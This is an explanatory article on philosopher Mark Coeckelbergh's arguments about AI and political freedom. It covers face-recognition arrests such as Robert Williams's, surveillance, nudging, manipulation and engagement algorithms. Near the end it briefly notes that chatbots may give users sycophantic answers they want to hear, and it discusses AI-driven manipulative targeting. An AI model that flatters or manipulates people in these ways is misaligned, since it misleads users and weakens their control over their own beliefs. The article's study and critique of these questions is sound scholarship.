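# Mark Coeckelbergh on AI, nudging, manipulation and political freedom

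## Who is Mark Coeckelbergh, and which kinds of freedom does he distinguish?

Mark Coeckelbergh, born in Leuven in 1975, is a Belgian philosopher of technology known for his work on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence. In his books since 2021, he has argued that ethics alone is too narrow a basis for judging AI, and that people should also apply political principles, above all freedom. He thinks AI can reduce freedom in several ways. Police can arrest someone because of a false match from a face-recognition program. A shop or a ministry can steer what people choose without forbidding anything. A company can have power over people who cannot hold it to account. No single notion of freedom covers all of these harms, so much of his argument depends on distinguishing several.

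### Career and writings

Coeckelbergh has been Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology in Vienna since 2015, according to the University of Vienna's *Mark Coeckelbergh* page. He took his first degree in social and political sciences at Leuven, then moved to England to study philosophy and finished a doctorate at Birmingham in 2003. In his thesis, *The Metaphysics of Autonomy*, he tried to reconcile ancient and modern ideals of the person. Autonomy, which means governing one's choices by one's own reasoning, is also the idea behind his later complaint against AI nudging. He turned to the ethics of robotics at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, where he taught from 2007 to 2014.

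His *Bio* also lists a seat on the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and advisory work for the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, the Austrian UNESCO Commission, and national bodies in Austria and Belgium. He leads a centre for environmental and technology ethics at the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague, which helps to explain why climate change comes up repeatedly in his writing on freedom.

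Coeckelbergh's run of works on freedom and AI began in 2021. Early that year, in the interview *The Price of Freedom* (Höller, 2021), Christian Höller asked him whether a top-down approach could solve the pandemic. Coeckelbergh answered that it would work, but at "the price of giving up freedom", so his next book would ask what kind of freedom to strive for. That book was *Green Leviathan or the Poetics of Political Liberty* (2021), on AI and climate policy. He followed it with an introductory survey, *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022), and a short essay drawing on both books, *Freedom in the Anthropocene* (2023).

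Coeckelbergh published three relevant works in 2024: the book *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It*, a paper on AI and the common good, and a paper on care robots with the philosopher Júlia Pareto. The care robot paper, *Social Assistive Robotics* (Pareto and Coeckelbergh, 2024), has some of his most careful definitions of freedom. The University of Vienna's *Publications* list for 2026 includes an article with Dorsch and Vierkant on recommendation algorithms and epistemic agency (a person's control over forming and revising their own beliefs), an article on "technofascism", and a book, *Artificial Religion*.

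### Why AI calls for political philosophy

Coeckelbergh starts from a familiar claim in the philosophy of technology, that a technology serves ends but also shapes them. Suppose a supermarket buys software to fill its shifts more cheaply. The software can forecast customer numbers by the quarter-hour, and before long "a good schedule" means one that follows those forecasts, a goal nobody at the supermarket had before the software arrived. Coeckelbergh's 2024 book challenges the view, held by many commentators, that whether AI does good or harm depends entirely on how people use it. Ahn (2025), in *Mark Coeckelbergh Wants "Democratic AI" to Build a Common World*, finds this challenge compelling.

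Pareto and Coeckelbergh give two reasons for the general claim. People build their assumptions about the world into what they make, and what they make changes how other people see the world and act in it. One of their examples, taken from the political theorist Langdon Winner, is that the planner Robert Moses designed bridges on Long Island to keep poorer people and racial minorities away from Jones Beach. Another is the contraceptive pill, which changed women's social standing by separating sex from reproduction. The pill is the better example because its effect on social relations went well beyond preventing pregnancy, whereas a defender of the neutral-tool view can say that Moses put bridges to a bad use.

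Coeckelbergh applies the claim to AI, calling it "political through and through" in his 2022 book, as quoted in Babushkina's *Power, Knowledge, and AI in Political Decision-Making* (2023). Jordan, in a review also titled *The Political Philosophy of AI*, picks out a more exact version, that AI "transforms the conditions under which politics is done". Coeckelbergh infers that evaluating AI requires political philosophy "next to ethics", with freedom, justice and democracy as its standards. He and Pareto complain that ethicists of care robots mostly ask what a robot does to the patient in front of it, and seldom ask who decides that there will be robots or who profits.

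This argument shows that "it depends how you use it" is too simple. It does not show that AI threatens freedom, because a technology that is not neutral might just as well favour freedom. Coeckelbergh seems to accept this, since the thesis of his 2024 book concerns AI as companies and governments now develop and use it, and he wants a more democratic kind. Schmidt, in a *Book review* published in 2024, points out that echo chambers on social media may owe as much to the platforms' pursuit of profit as to AI. The same doubt applies to much of what Coeckelbergh writes about steering and surveillance. He would presumably reply that the profit motive and the technology are hard to separate, as he told Höller that technology and the social and political system connect in complex ways.

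In the same interview he doubted that general AI was possible, and called it dangerous to dwell on far-off scenarios while political problems go unsolved. His arguments about freedom concern the power that some people hold over others through AI, and do not rest on his doubts about general AI.

### Negative, positive and republican freedom

Take a worker in that supermarket, whose shifts now reach her through an app.

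*Negative freedom* is the absence of interference, coercion or obstruction by other people or the state. The term became common through the liberal philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who distinguished two questions about liberty in a 1958 essay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003), the negative concept answers the question of how much room a person has to act without interference from others. If the manager refuses the worker's request to leave early and will punish her for going anyway, the worker lacks negative freedom in that respect. She has negative freedom over her shifts if she may take or refuse any of them without penalty. Illness might still keep her at home, but on Berlin's view that is an inability to work rather than a lack of freedom.

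Berlin also asked who or what controls a person's choice. *Positive freedom* is being master of oneself, and Coeckelbergh treats it mainly as autonomy. The app that lets the worker refuse anything could still show her the Sunday night shift first, with the box already ticked, late in the evening, when her past behaviour suggests that she will accept almost anything. If she taps "accept", her negative freedom is untouched, because nobody stopped her from refusing. Yet it is hard to maintain that she governed the choice by her own reasoning.

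Pareto and Coeckelbergh think positive freedom requires more than clear thinking. A person must also be able to act on her reasons, which depends partly on social and economic conditions. They borrow the idea of adaptive preferences from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. These are wishes that people have adjusted to what they can get. For example, a worker may come to like night shifts because she has given up hope of any others.

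Berlin distrusted positive freedom. He argued that once people divide the self into a rational part and an impulsive part, somebody will claim to know what the rational part wants and use force in its name. The philosopher John Christman has tried to avoid this problem by judging desires only by how they came about, not by their content. On his view, a desire is free if it comes from informed reflection and unfree if it comes from manipulation. Coeckelbergh's complaint about manipulation fits this version of positive freedom well, since he objects to how the choice comes about.

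A person has *republican freedom* when she is not subject to another's arbitrary or unaccountable power, even if that power is never used. Its leading theorist, Philip Pettit, calls it non-domination. Suppose the supermarket drops the ticked box and the late-night offers, and the worker chooses her hours after proper thought. The manager can still cut her to zero hours next week without a reason or any appeal, though he is kind and has never done so. She has negative freedom and governs her own choices, but he dominates her. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose master never interferes.

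Interference without domination is also possible. Imagine that the staff have voted for a limit on weekly hours, can reopen the matter, and can appeal against mistakes. When the app refuses her an extra shift, she suffers interference but not domination, because the power over her has to follow interests that she and her colleagues have avowed. Republicans have already applied the idea of non-domination to employers and workers. *Human Freedom in the Age of AI* sets out three risks, one of which is that AI gives employers new forms of control and so new opportunities for domination.

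Philosophers dispute whether this is a third kind of freedom. Defenders of negative freedom reply that the worker with the kind manager is less free in the ordinary sense, because she runs a higher risk of interference later and may have to please him to get her hours. Republicans answer that she is unfree because he can interfere, however unlikely he is to do so. But by that standard almost everyone is unfree, since any passer-by could in principle attack anyone. Republicans have therefore narrowed the requirement, so that others must be unable to interfere *with impunity*, and their critics ask how much impunity is too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in June 2026, leaves the question open. The dispute matters less for Coeckelbergh's practical proposals than for his theory. Appeals and accountability would protect the worker on either view, but if the critics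 are right, a republican argument about AI is an argument about negative freedom that takes account of future risks.

### Nudges, choice architecture and manipulation

A *nudge* is a change to the setting of a choice that steers people predictably without removing options or making any of them much harder or more expensive to choose. *Choice architecture* is the way options are arranged and presented, including defaults, order and prominence. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised both terms in their book *Nudge* (2008). The ticked box beside the Sunday shift is a nudge as long as the worker can easily untick it without a penalty such as docked pay.

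Thaler and Sunstein call their position libertarian paternalism. Paternalism means steering or restricting people for what someone else judges to be their own good. Thaler and Sunstein consider their version libertarian because nudges remove no options, and they claim that nudges therefore preserve freedom. Coeckelbergh agrees that nudges preserve negative freedom. In his 2023 essay he describes a nudge that makes meals without meat easier to choose, and finds no coercion in it. His objection to nudging concerns autonomy. He compares such nudges with Amazon's product recommendations, but those may serve the retailer, in which case they are not paternalist. Similarly, the supermarket in the Sunday shift example uses the same technique as a paternalist nudger, but it is not being paternalist if it only wants to fill its rota.

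*Manipulation* is harder to define. It is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires. Pareto and Coeckelbergh define it as an intentional and immoral way of influencing someone's decisions. The account in *On artificial intelligence and manipulation* requires intention, an outcome that favours one side, a lack of transparency, and a violation of autonomy. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, does not require secrecy and describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless".

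The choice of definition affects how real cases are judged. Suppose nobody at the supermarket planned the late-evening offers, and the software arrived at that timing because it filled more shifts. The company may not be guilty of manipulation under a definition that requires intention, but it probably would be under one that looks for carelessness. Pareto and Coeckelbergh's definition includes the word "immoral", so anyone who uses it must show that an influence is wrong before calling it manipulation, and cannot cite the label as proof of the wrong. This matters for Coeckelbergh's 2023 essay, where he moves from nudging to "covert manipulation" within a few sentences, although a nudge can be open.

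### The freedom chapter of *The Political Philosophy of AI*

Coeckelbergh distinguishes five conceptions of freedom in chapter 2 of the 2022 book. The first two are negative freedom, which he applies to surveillance and law enforcement, and autonomy, which he uses to discuss nudging. The third is self-realization and emancipation, which he draws from Hegel and Marx. The last two are political participation and freedom of speech, which he uses to discuss elections, misinformation and who gets to decide about AI.

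Under self-realization, Coeckelbergh argues that people who produce data for large technology companies are open to exploitation. He also raises the problem of robot "slavery", as Uzuegbunam (2024) also notes in *Mark Coeckelbergh, The Political Philosophy of AI*. He worries that replacing workers with robots, conceived as slaves, continues an old habit of thinking in terms of masters and slaves. Jordan objects that the book gives one sentence to Hegel's dialectic of master and slave, which is difficult for newcomers. Jordan finds the whole book too quick and too short of worked examples. The complaint is fair to the extent that Coeckelbergh often names a threat to freedom and moves on before answering the obvious replies.

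Republican freedom is not one of the five, but Coeckelbergh partly covers it by extending negative freedom to include the mere risk of interference. Republican vocabulary becomes prominent in his work in 2024. According to Ahn, he worries in that year's book that AI helps capitalism and technocracy gain ground over "democratic republicanism". In the paper on the common good, Coeckelbergh (2024) draws on the republican tradition to argue for a more active role for citizens, and his paper with Pareto, from the same year, sets out Pettit's concept of non-domination in full. The two ideas are related, but Pettit sees political participation as a means of keeping power in check, not as part of freedom itself, while the active citizen is central to the common-good paper.

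## How does AI surveillance threaten negative freedom?

In chapter 2 of *The Political Philosophy of AI*, Coeckelbergh first describes the most obvious way AI can take away people's negative freedom. A program flags someone, and an official then arrests, detains or turns away that person. Few people would deny that this is interference. But Coeckelbergh also suggests that people can lose negative freedom merely by being at risk of such treatment, and some philosophers who have thought carefully about what interference is disagree.

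### Arrests, borders and the Williams case

Coeckelbergh opens the book with Robert Williams, whom he compares to Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns why he is under arrest. In January 2020 Detroit police telephoned Williams at his office and asked him to come in to be arrested. He had done nothing wrong, so he did not go, and an hour later officers arrested him on his front lawn in front of his wife and daughters. They suspected him of stealing watches from a shop in 2018 because a face-recognition program had matched his driver's licence photo to a man on the shop's security video, according to CBS News' *Detroit will pay $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. "I guess the computer got it wrong," one of the detectives said. In all, Williams spent 30 hours in an overcrowded detention facility, according to Metro Times, and slept on a cement floor.

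Coeckelbergh blames a faulty program combined with bad police work. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, explains how the combination works in its *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024). Police ran a search on a poor image, put the matched person's photo in a line-up, and showed the line-up to a witness. Because the program picks out faces that look like the culprit's, a witness may well choose the same face for the same reason. The line-up then seems to confirm the match but adds almost no independent evidence.

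Williams sued in April 2021, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and a change of rules. Detroit police may no longer hold a line-up based on a face match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based only on a match and a line-up. A detective must first document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. The department must also audit every case since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain a warrant, and a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. Fortune (2024) reports that the police chief had already tightened the policy in August 2023, after officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. The judge in her lawsuit found the arrest troubling but dismissed the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025).

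Coeckelbergh repeats the New York Times' suggestion that this may have been the first known account of an American wrongfully arrested because of a flawed face match. Other cases have since come to light. The ACLU of Georgia lists at least fourteen publicly known cases, including two arrests in 2019 that preceded his. In one recent lawsuit, a Tennessee grandmother who spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota is seeking $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

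Rules like Detroit's may not be enough. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, although his complaint says that department policy already treated a face match as only a lead. In November 2026 a federal judge let his suit against the detective proceed, holding that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026).

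Errors at borders can affect many more people. Coeckelbergh points to the spread of face recognition, fingerprinting and iris scans at airports and crossings, where a mistake can mean a false arrest or a refusal of asylum, and where even a "small" margin of error may affect thousands of travellers. If a system wrongly flagged one traveller in a thousand, an airport handling 100,000 people a day would wrongly stop a hundred of them. He also worries that predictive policing, in which police use machine learning to forecast crime, may lead to unjustified decisions to lock people up. Defendants may be unable to find out how those decisions were made, which makes the decisions hard to contest. In the Dutch-language interview *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren* (Hulstaert, 2026), he says that American immigration enforcement relies more and more on AI, with little transparency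 and limited public control.

Inaccuracy is not the only problem. If the program had been right about Williams, the arrest would still have taken away his negative freedom, since he would have been just as confined. The error matters because it made the arrest unjustified. More accurate software would mean fewer unjustified arrests, but it would also let the police find and stop more people, and whether that is good depends on whom they are looking for.

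### From interference to the risk of interference

Coeckelbergh tentatively proposes that negative freedom could include freedom from being *at risk* of interference. His examples are surveillance that keeps people in slavery or exploitation, and the monitoring of employees at work. His model is the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates cannot see whether anyone is watching them. Because they might be watched at any moment, they behave as if they always are, and the guards seldom have to intervene physically. The philosopher Michel Foucault later used the Panopticon to explain how modern institutions discipline people.

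Coeckelbergh's everyday example is the speed camera, which makes drivers slow down whether or not it works. He seems to reason that people who know they may be watched expect a penalty for stepping out of line, so they act differently even though nobody physically forces them to. Surveillance can therefore control people as chains and overseers once did. If chains take away negative freedom, it would be odd to say that surveillance leaves it intact.

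Coeckelbergh's argument shifts between risk and fear. He writes that the risk of interference is sufficient because it creates fear, but a person can have one without the other. Much surveillance is hidden, as he points out, and someone who does not know that the police are collecting her phone data is at risk without being afraid. A driver who brakes for a broken speed camera fears a fine but is at no risk of one from that camera.

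### The strict view, and the camera that does not work

On a strict view of negative freedom, neither the risk nor the fear reduces freedom. *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty* (Garnett, 2022) traces this view to Thomas Hobbes, who held that only external obstacles to movement take away liberty and that "Feare, and Liberty are consistent". The modern philosopher Hillel Steiner agrees that threats do not reduce freedom. On this view, a driver who slows down for a camera is still free to speed. Nothing physically stops her, so slowing down is her choice, even though she dislikes the reason for it.

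Most modern defenders of negative freedom find this view too strict, and they have a good reply, which Garnett credits to J. P. Day, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, among others. When a mugger demands your wallet or your life, you remain free to keep the wallet, but you lose the freedom to keep it and go home unhurt. The threat makes that combination physically impossible, so even someone who thinks that freedom is only the absence of physical obstacles can count this as a loss of freedom. The same applies to the driver. With a working camera ahead, she can speed or spend the money that would go on the fine, but she can't do both. If the camera catches only some speeders, it is natural to say that she loses the combination to a lesser degree.

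This reply supports much of Coeckelbergh's claim. It applies to the Panopticon as long as there is sometimes a guard in the tower. It also applies to hidden surveillance, because the person loses the combination whether or not they know they are being watched.

It does not cover a camera that never works. If there are no police nearby either, the driver can speed past and keep her money, and her only problem is that she doesn't know it. Kramer accepts this result in a similar case, in which a kidnapper forgets to lock the shed where he is holding a woman. She believes the door is locked and never tries it. Kramer holds that she is free to leave and merely fails to use her freedom.

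Garnett thinks this is mistaken, and he offers a case much like the dead camera. A has put a chip in B's heart that can kill B at the press of a button, and uses the threat to make B serve A's every whim. After five years the chip fails without anyone noticing, and the two carry on as before for another five. If freedom is only the absence of prevention, B became free the moment the chip failed, even though B kept serving A for fear of death. Garnett concludes that negative freedom requires both that people are not prevented from acting and that they are not coerced when they act.

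If Garnett is right, the dead camera can reduce freedom after all. The state demands that drivers keep to the limit, and the driver obeys because she expects punishment. But this supports Coeckelbergh's verdict, not his explanation. A dead camera creates no *risk* of interference. On Garnett's account, the driver suffers actual interference in the form of coercion, so the example gives no reason to extend negative freedom to mere risks. The example is also rather unusual, because authorities that use dummy cameras usually mix them with real ones. A driver who cannot tell them apart does lose the option of speeding along the whole route without a fine, and Kramer could accept that this reduces her freedom without relying on Garnett's account.

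Coercion also requires somebody who wants something done, so it doesn't cover the kind of risk Williams described after his settlement, when he said in the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* that "what happened to me could have happened to anyone". Nobody was threatening him to change his behaviour, and he could not have avoided arrest by behaving better. This seems a better example for Coeckelbergh than the speed camera. A false match can lead to the arrest of someone who has obeyed every rule, so living under such a system makes all of that person's plans slightly less secure. A defender of negative freedom can count this risk as a loss in proportion to its probability. The probability is tiny for most people, but larger for Black people if, as the ACLU says, the programs misidentify them more often.

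### Companies, other users and privacy

Coeckelbergh distinguishes "vertical" surveillance, by governments and social media companies, from "horizontal" surveillance, in which users watch one another through platforms whose algorithms decide what they see. He adds *sousveillance*, in which people record events with their own portable devices. He treats privacy in these settings as a negative freedom, the freedom from interference in the personal sphere, and borrows the philosopher Carissa Véliz's idea that a liberal society should expose no more of people's lives to public scrutiny than it needs to.

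Coeckelbergh grants that people post holiday photos and wear fitness trackers by choice, but answers that others can later use the resulting data against them. He gives two cases involving Fitbit, a wearable activity tracker. American police used a woman's Fitbit data to charge her with falsely reporting a rape, and investigators used data from the device in a murder case. The cases show that data given for one purpose can lead to a prosecution, but not that anyone acted wrongly, since evidence that helps convict a murderer is good to have. The interference with freedom still comes from the police and the courts rather than from the surveillance itself.

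The argument about combinations suggests that watching can itself be an interference. Someone whose phone reports her location can still visit a clinic, but she loses the option of visiting it without anyone knowing, which is the option that matters to some patients. Coeckelbergh could use this argument to count privacy as negative freedom without pointing to a later arrest. The argument does not make all recording a threat. Uzuegbunam notes that sousveillance can help citizens hold institutions to account, and a neighbour who films a wrongful arrest may be protecting someone's freedom.

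Ahn reports that Coeckelbergh's 2024 book groups surveillance with censorship and automated bureaucracy under the heading of "digital authoritarianism". His account of how it works had shifted by 2026, when he told Hulstaert that "technofascism", a term he admits to using for rhetorical effect, needs no open coercion because pleasure, convenience and automation discipline people instead. The Panopticon, by contrast, controlled people through fear. If people comply because they enjoy it and nobody threatens them, it is hard to see what negative freedom they have lost, so the complaint has to be about their autonomy.

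### Robots that restrain people

Robots make the interference physical again. Coeckelbergh imagines a robot that stops a small child from falling out of a window, or keeps an elderly person with cognitive impairments from leaving the house and walking into traffic. This is paternalism through surveillance followed by restraint. He cites the roboticists Noel and Amanda Sharkey, who saw such uses as a "slippery slope towards authoritarian robotics".

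In 2022 he called this scenario more realistic than the "science-fiction" one in which a superintelligent AI takes power, although he granted that a takeover might also deprive people of their liberty. He had expressed the same view in his 2021 interview with Höller, and he has held it since. After his appointment to the UN panel in 2026, he said in UNRIC's *Belgian philosopher* that the risk is "not so much" that AI will take over. His examples have changed from robots that lock doors to convincing chatbots, which may be dangerous for children, lonely people and people with mental health problems.

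The comparison was weak even in 2022, because Coeckelbergh gave no estimate for either danger and his cases of restraint were hypothetical. AI has become far more capable since then, so anyone who repeats the comparison today needs a new argument. Scale matters as well as likelihood, since a takeover could take away everyone's freedom, while a robot that wrongly confines a patient takes away one person's.

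### Who has to justify the restriction?

Coeckelbergh thinks some restrictions on freedom can be justified. He takes from John Stuart Mill the principle that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. Someone who uses AI to restrict people must show either that there is a considerable risk of harm or that another principle, such as justice, outweighs freedom. This is harder to show if the technology makes mistakes, as it did with Williams, or does damage of its own, as when a robot injures the person it is restraining. Coeckelbergh adds that one could appeal to rights to liberty, which do not depend on weighing consequences.

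Mill offers less support on robots than this suggests. He thought that adults could be coerced to prevent harm to *others* but not for their own good, though he made an exception for children. The child at the window is therefore an easy case. It is harder to decide what to do about an elderly man with mild memory loss who wants to walk to the shops alone, because "a considerable risk of harm" does not settle his case until someone has decided whether a risk to himself counts.

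The principle works much better when applied to the police. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio only after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. In effect, the match had put the burden of proof on him. The Detroit settlement requires the detective to find other evidence before asking for a warrant, which puts the burden back on the detective.

If the risk of arrest reduces freedom, and not only arrest itself, the police have to justify their cameras as well as each arrest. That includes justifying the cameras' effect on people the police will never stop. A speed camera outside a school would be easy to justify, but running face recognition on everyone who walks through a city's main station would be much harder to justify.

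## Why does he think AI nudging and manipulation undermine autonomy?

Surveillance makes people comply through fear of a penalty. Coeckelbergh thinks that influences that involve no threat, such as a shop's product recommendations or a canteen menu that lists lentil curry above beef, can also make people less free, because they weaken people's control over their own choices. He has since extended this criticism from people's choices to their beliefs.

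### The argument against nudging

The shortest version is in Coeckelbergh's 2023 essay on freedom and climate change. Step by step, it goes roughly like this:

1. A nudge removes no options and forces nobody, so it leaves negative freedom intact.
2. It works by changing the setting of a choice, which bypasses the person's own rational decision-making.
3. Somebody else has decided what is good for that person.
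4. People whose choices come about in this way are not masters of themselves.
5. So a nudge takes away positive freedom, even though it preserves negative freedom.

To extend Coeckelbergh's example of meat-free food, suppose an office canteen moves a meat-free curry to the top of its ordering app, and more people order it. Anyone who wants beef can still scroll down. Coeckelbergh would object that the canteen changed what people ate without giving them a reason to eat it. It could have told them about emissions from cattle, and they could have agreed or disagreed. He thinks AI is an excellent tool for this kind of influence, as Amazon's recommendations already show.

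The third step matters less than it seems. If the canteen acts for the sake of the climate, most of the benefit goes to other people, so it has not really decided what is good for the diner. And if bypassing someone's reasoning is wrong, it is wrong whoever benefits. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim that nudges bypass reasoning.

The canteen is a weak example of that, because it is hard to see what reasoning it bypassed. Many diners don't much care what they have for lunch and take the first thing that looks good. The app has to list something first, and if it had listed the beef, these diners would have ordered that with no more thought.

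Coeckelbergh could answer that an arrangement somebody chose to change people's behaviour is different from one nobody chose. Sætra and Mills (2022), in *Psychological interference, liberty and technology*, make a similar distinction about physical obstacles. A rock in the path reduces people's liberty only if somebody put it there to block the way. This distinction explains why the canteen is responsible for its influence, but not why that influence would be serious. Coeckelbergh writes that covert manipulation "destroys" positive freedom, which is too strong a word for the way a canteen arranges its food. It is more plausible that autonomy comes in degrees, and that people lose more of it when the decision is important and the influence is hard to notice or resist.

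### What personal data adds

An ordinary nudge is the same for everyone. A canteen arranging its food relies at most on people's general tendency to pick the first item. Sætra and Mills explain that personal data lets a nudger target one person's particular weaknesses and fit both the content and the timing to that person. Data about many people also improves the general theory of what people are susceptible to. Sætra and Mills imagine a political party that shows each voter images of people the voter admires, in situations hinting that those people voted for the party. The party relies on the good feelings these images evoke, without giving a reason or even asking for a vote.

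Software can also keep adjusting to how people respond. When a customer ignores a recommendation, the shop learns something about her and can try another. Coeckelbergh's political example is Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy whose use of Facebook data he discusses in *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022). Donald Trump's 2016 campaign used such data to target voters by personality type, and AI tested thousands of variations of an advertisement before the campaign chose one to place.

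Automatic testing picks whichever version changes behaviour, whether it gives people a good reason or exploits a weakness, and nobody has to know why it works. This makes Coeckelbergh's second step more plausible than it was in the canteen example. It also makes the influence harder to resist. A diner who notices that the curry always comes first can learn to scroll down, but that won't help her if the system changes its trick whenever the old one stops working.

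### From choices to beliefs

In the same 2022 paper, Coeckelbergh applies the argument to epistemic agency, or control over one's own beliefs. He thinks democracy depends on it, because voting and public debate assume that citizens have some control over their political beliefs. A citizen brainwashed by a regime can still vote, but the vote expresses the regime's opinion.

His main example is a woman called Claire, whom he borrows from the philosopher Patrick Bondy and discusses most fully in *AI and Epistemic Agency* (2025). Claire is white, grew up in a racist environment and came to believe that white people are superior. Later she learns that there is no scientific evidence for this, and she wants to give the belief up. Coeckelbergh asks how AI could make that harder.

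Someone with an interest in keeping racist beliefs alive might do this deliberately, using AI to profile Claire and target her with propaganda. It could also happen unintentionally, because her feeds and search results come mostly from people who share the belief. Coeckelbergh follows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen in distinguishing an *epistemic bubble*, in which other voices are missing, from an *echo chamber*, whose members have learned to distrust them. Showing Claire other views might help her out of a bubble, but in an echo chamber she would probably dismiss them, and Coeckelbergh admits that more varied information may not work there.

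He also worries about the kind of knowledge AI offers. Suppose Claire reads that white people in her society tend to be more successful. The statistic may be true, but it doesn't explain why, and discrimination would produce the same correlation. Software shows her the statistic, but finding the causes takes work, so she may stop there and keep her belief.

Coeckelbergh compares Claire's situation to nudging. Nobody forbids her to change her mind, but her "epistemic architecture" makes her old belief the default and a new one harder to adopt. The comparison isn't exact, because a nudge is supposed to be easy to avoid. If changing her mind takes only a little extra effort, her epistemic agency is almost intact. Coeckelbergh seems to have in mind something stronger than a nudge, which would take her a lot of effort to overcome.

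The argument is stronger for beliefs than for choices about lunch in one respect, because beliefs are supposed to follow evidence, while there is often no right answer about what to eat. If Claire keeps her belief because her feed leaves out the evidence against it, her reasoning has gone wrong regardless of what anyone thinks is good for her. This is true whether or not anyone intended the omission, so Coeckelbergh can say that she has lost epistemic agency without first settling whether an algorithm can manipulate.

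But the evidence for bubbles is mixed. Coeckelbergh acknowledges research suggesting that people interested in politics use a wide variety of media, and other research that found depolarization. He says his argument holds only to the extent that the bubbles exist. He also grants that small communities have always produced them, though he thinks AI makes them faster, broader and more closely fitted to the individual. Claire acquired the belief from her upbringing, so we can't tell from her case how much the algorithm adds.

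His point about statistics conflates two problems. In Claire's case, the software shows her a correlation. In another of his examples, someone searching for information about COVID-19 gets conspiracy theories, because people who search for the topic also tend to believe in them. He never sees the correlation the software uses to decide what to show him, so this is a problem with recommendations and has little to do with statistical knowledge. The point is also dated, because Claire can now ask a chatbot why white people in her country earn more and get an account of the causes in seconds. The bigger danger may be that the chatbot gives her the answer she wants to hear. *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026), a policy brief from CETE-P, the Prague centre where Coeckelbergh works, includes sycophantic responses in its list of problems.

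Fake videos and images raise a different problem, because they can harm someone who never believes any of them. Coeckelbergh argues that when people can no longer trust what they see, they start to doubt their ability to tell true from false. He calls the resulting feeling "epistemic shame", adapting the philosopher Günther Anders's idea that people feel ashamed beside their more perfect machines. People who feel this way may leave judgements about truth to whoever controls the detection software. That would be a loss of epistemic agency, although relying on a trustworthy expert is often reasonable.

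### Engagement algorithms

Coeckelbergh's 2026 article with John Dorsch and Tillmann Vierkant is subtitled "How engagement algorithms hijack epistemic agency", according to the University of Vienna. An engagement algorithm selects content that keeps people reading, watching and reacting. In *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* (2025), Coeckelbergh and his co-authors explain that such algorithms amplify content likely to trigger emotional reactions and so reinforce confirmation bias.

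CETE-P's brief, which Dorsch helped to write, describes in more detail how this affects belief. People come to treat it as a sign of truth when a claim is repeated, stands out, stirs their feelings or agrees with what they already think, although none of these is a reliable sign. In *Hijacking Epistemic Agency*, a research plan from 2022, Dorsch suggests that this happens because content that is easy to process makes people feel confident, and they mistake that feeling for a sign that the content is correct.

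This explanation applies even without bubbles. Claire's feed could be full of opposing views and still weaken her judgement, if the algorithm picks the versions most likely to annoy her. But the size of the effect is unclear. Dorsch cites a study of YouTube that found a 6.3% chance of getting from an innocuous video to a misogynistic one within five clicks. That figure measures what people might see, not whether they believe it.

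Like Klenk, the brief defines manipulation broadly enough to include unintended manipulation. Its definition would cover "careless influence", meaning influence that pursues a goal without regard for showing people reasons. The brief argues that the European Union's AI Act concentrates too much on subliminal techniques and deliberate manipulation. The broader definition fits engagement algorithms well, but it may also fit a perfume advertisement featuring a film star. Anyone who adopts it will have to say which careless influences are bad enough to matter.

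### Is negative freedom really untouched?

Sætra and Mills reject the first step of Coeckelbergh's argument. They think some nudges violate negative freedom, so a liberal can object to them without appealing to positive freedom.

Sætra and Mills distinguish four kinds of psychological interference. A coercive threat openly makes people act against their will, and a lie does so secretly. Rational persuasion openly changes someone's will with arguments. *Subversion of the will* changes it by means the person does not perceive or understand, such as exploiting a known bias. They find it hard to say that rational persuasion infringes on liberty, but they think subversion does, because liberty means acting on a will that formed without interference from other people.

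They support this with a comparison. If a strong man blocks the office door, a weaker colleague could in theory push him aside, yet most people would say that he is interfering with her. A well-aimed psychological technique may be just as hard to resist. If the colleague's physical weakness does not excuse the man, it is unclear why a person's psychological weakness should excuse the nudger.

The comparison works best when the person still wants to do what she is prevented from doing. The woman at the door wants to leave and can't, whereas a diner whom the app has steered towards curry no longer wants beef, and could have it if she did. To find a violation here, Sætra and Mills have to look at how her wish came about, which is usually treated as a question of autonomy. So their account may really be a theory of positive freedom. They would reply that they never appeal to an "authentic" self,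 which is what worried Berlin. But Christman's version of positive freedom avoids that worry too, because it looks only at how desires arise.

Coeckelbergh's conclusion would be stronger if Sætra and Mills were right, because manipulative nudges would then threaten two kinds of freedom. He would only have to give up his contrast between laws, which restrict negative freedom, and nudges, which don't. Sætra and Mills also don't object to all nudging. They count an influence as subversion only when the target can't reasonably be expected to understand it, which probably excludes putting sweets by the till, since most people know why shops do it.

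### Reminders and choice engines

Some nudges prompt people to think. For example, a text message from a dentist can remind a patient of an appointment she forgot, and she can then decide whether to go. Sætra and Mills suggest that reminders and information of this kind may be appeals to reason. If so, not all nudges bypass rational decision-making.

Coeckelbergh's best reply is to limit the claim to nudges that work in other ways, such as defaults and placement. He would then have to examine nudges case by case, and personal data makes some cases difficult. For example, a betting app might remind a customer of his unused credit late at night, just after payday. The information is true, but the app has timed it for when he is least able to weigh it.

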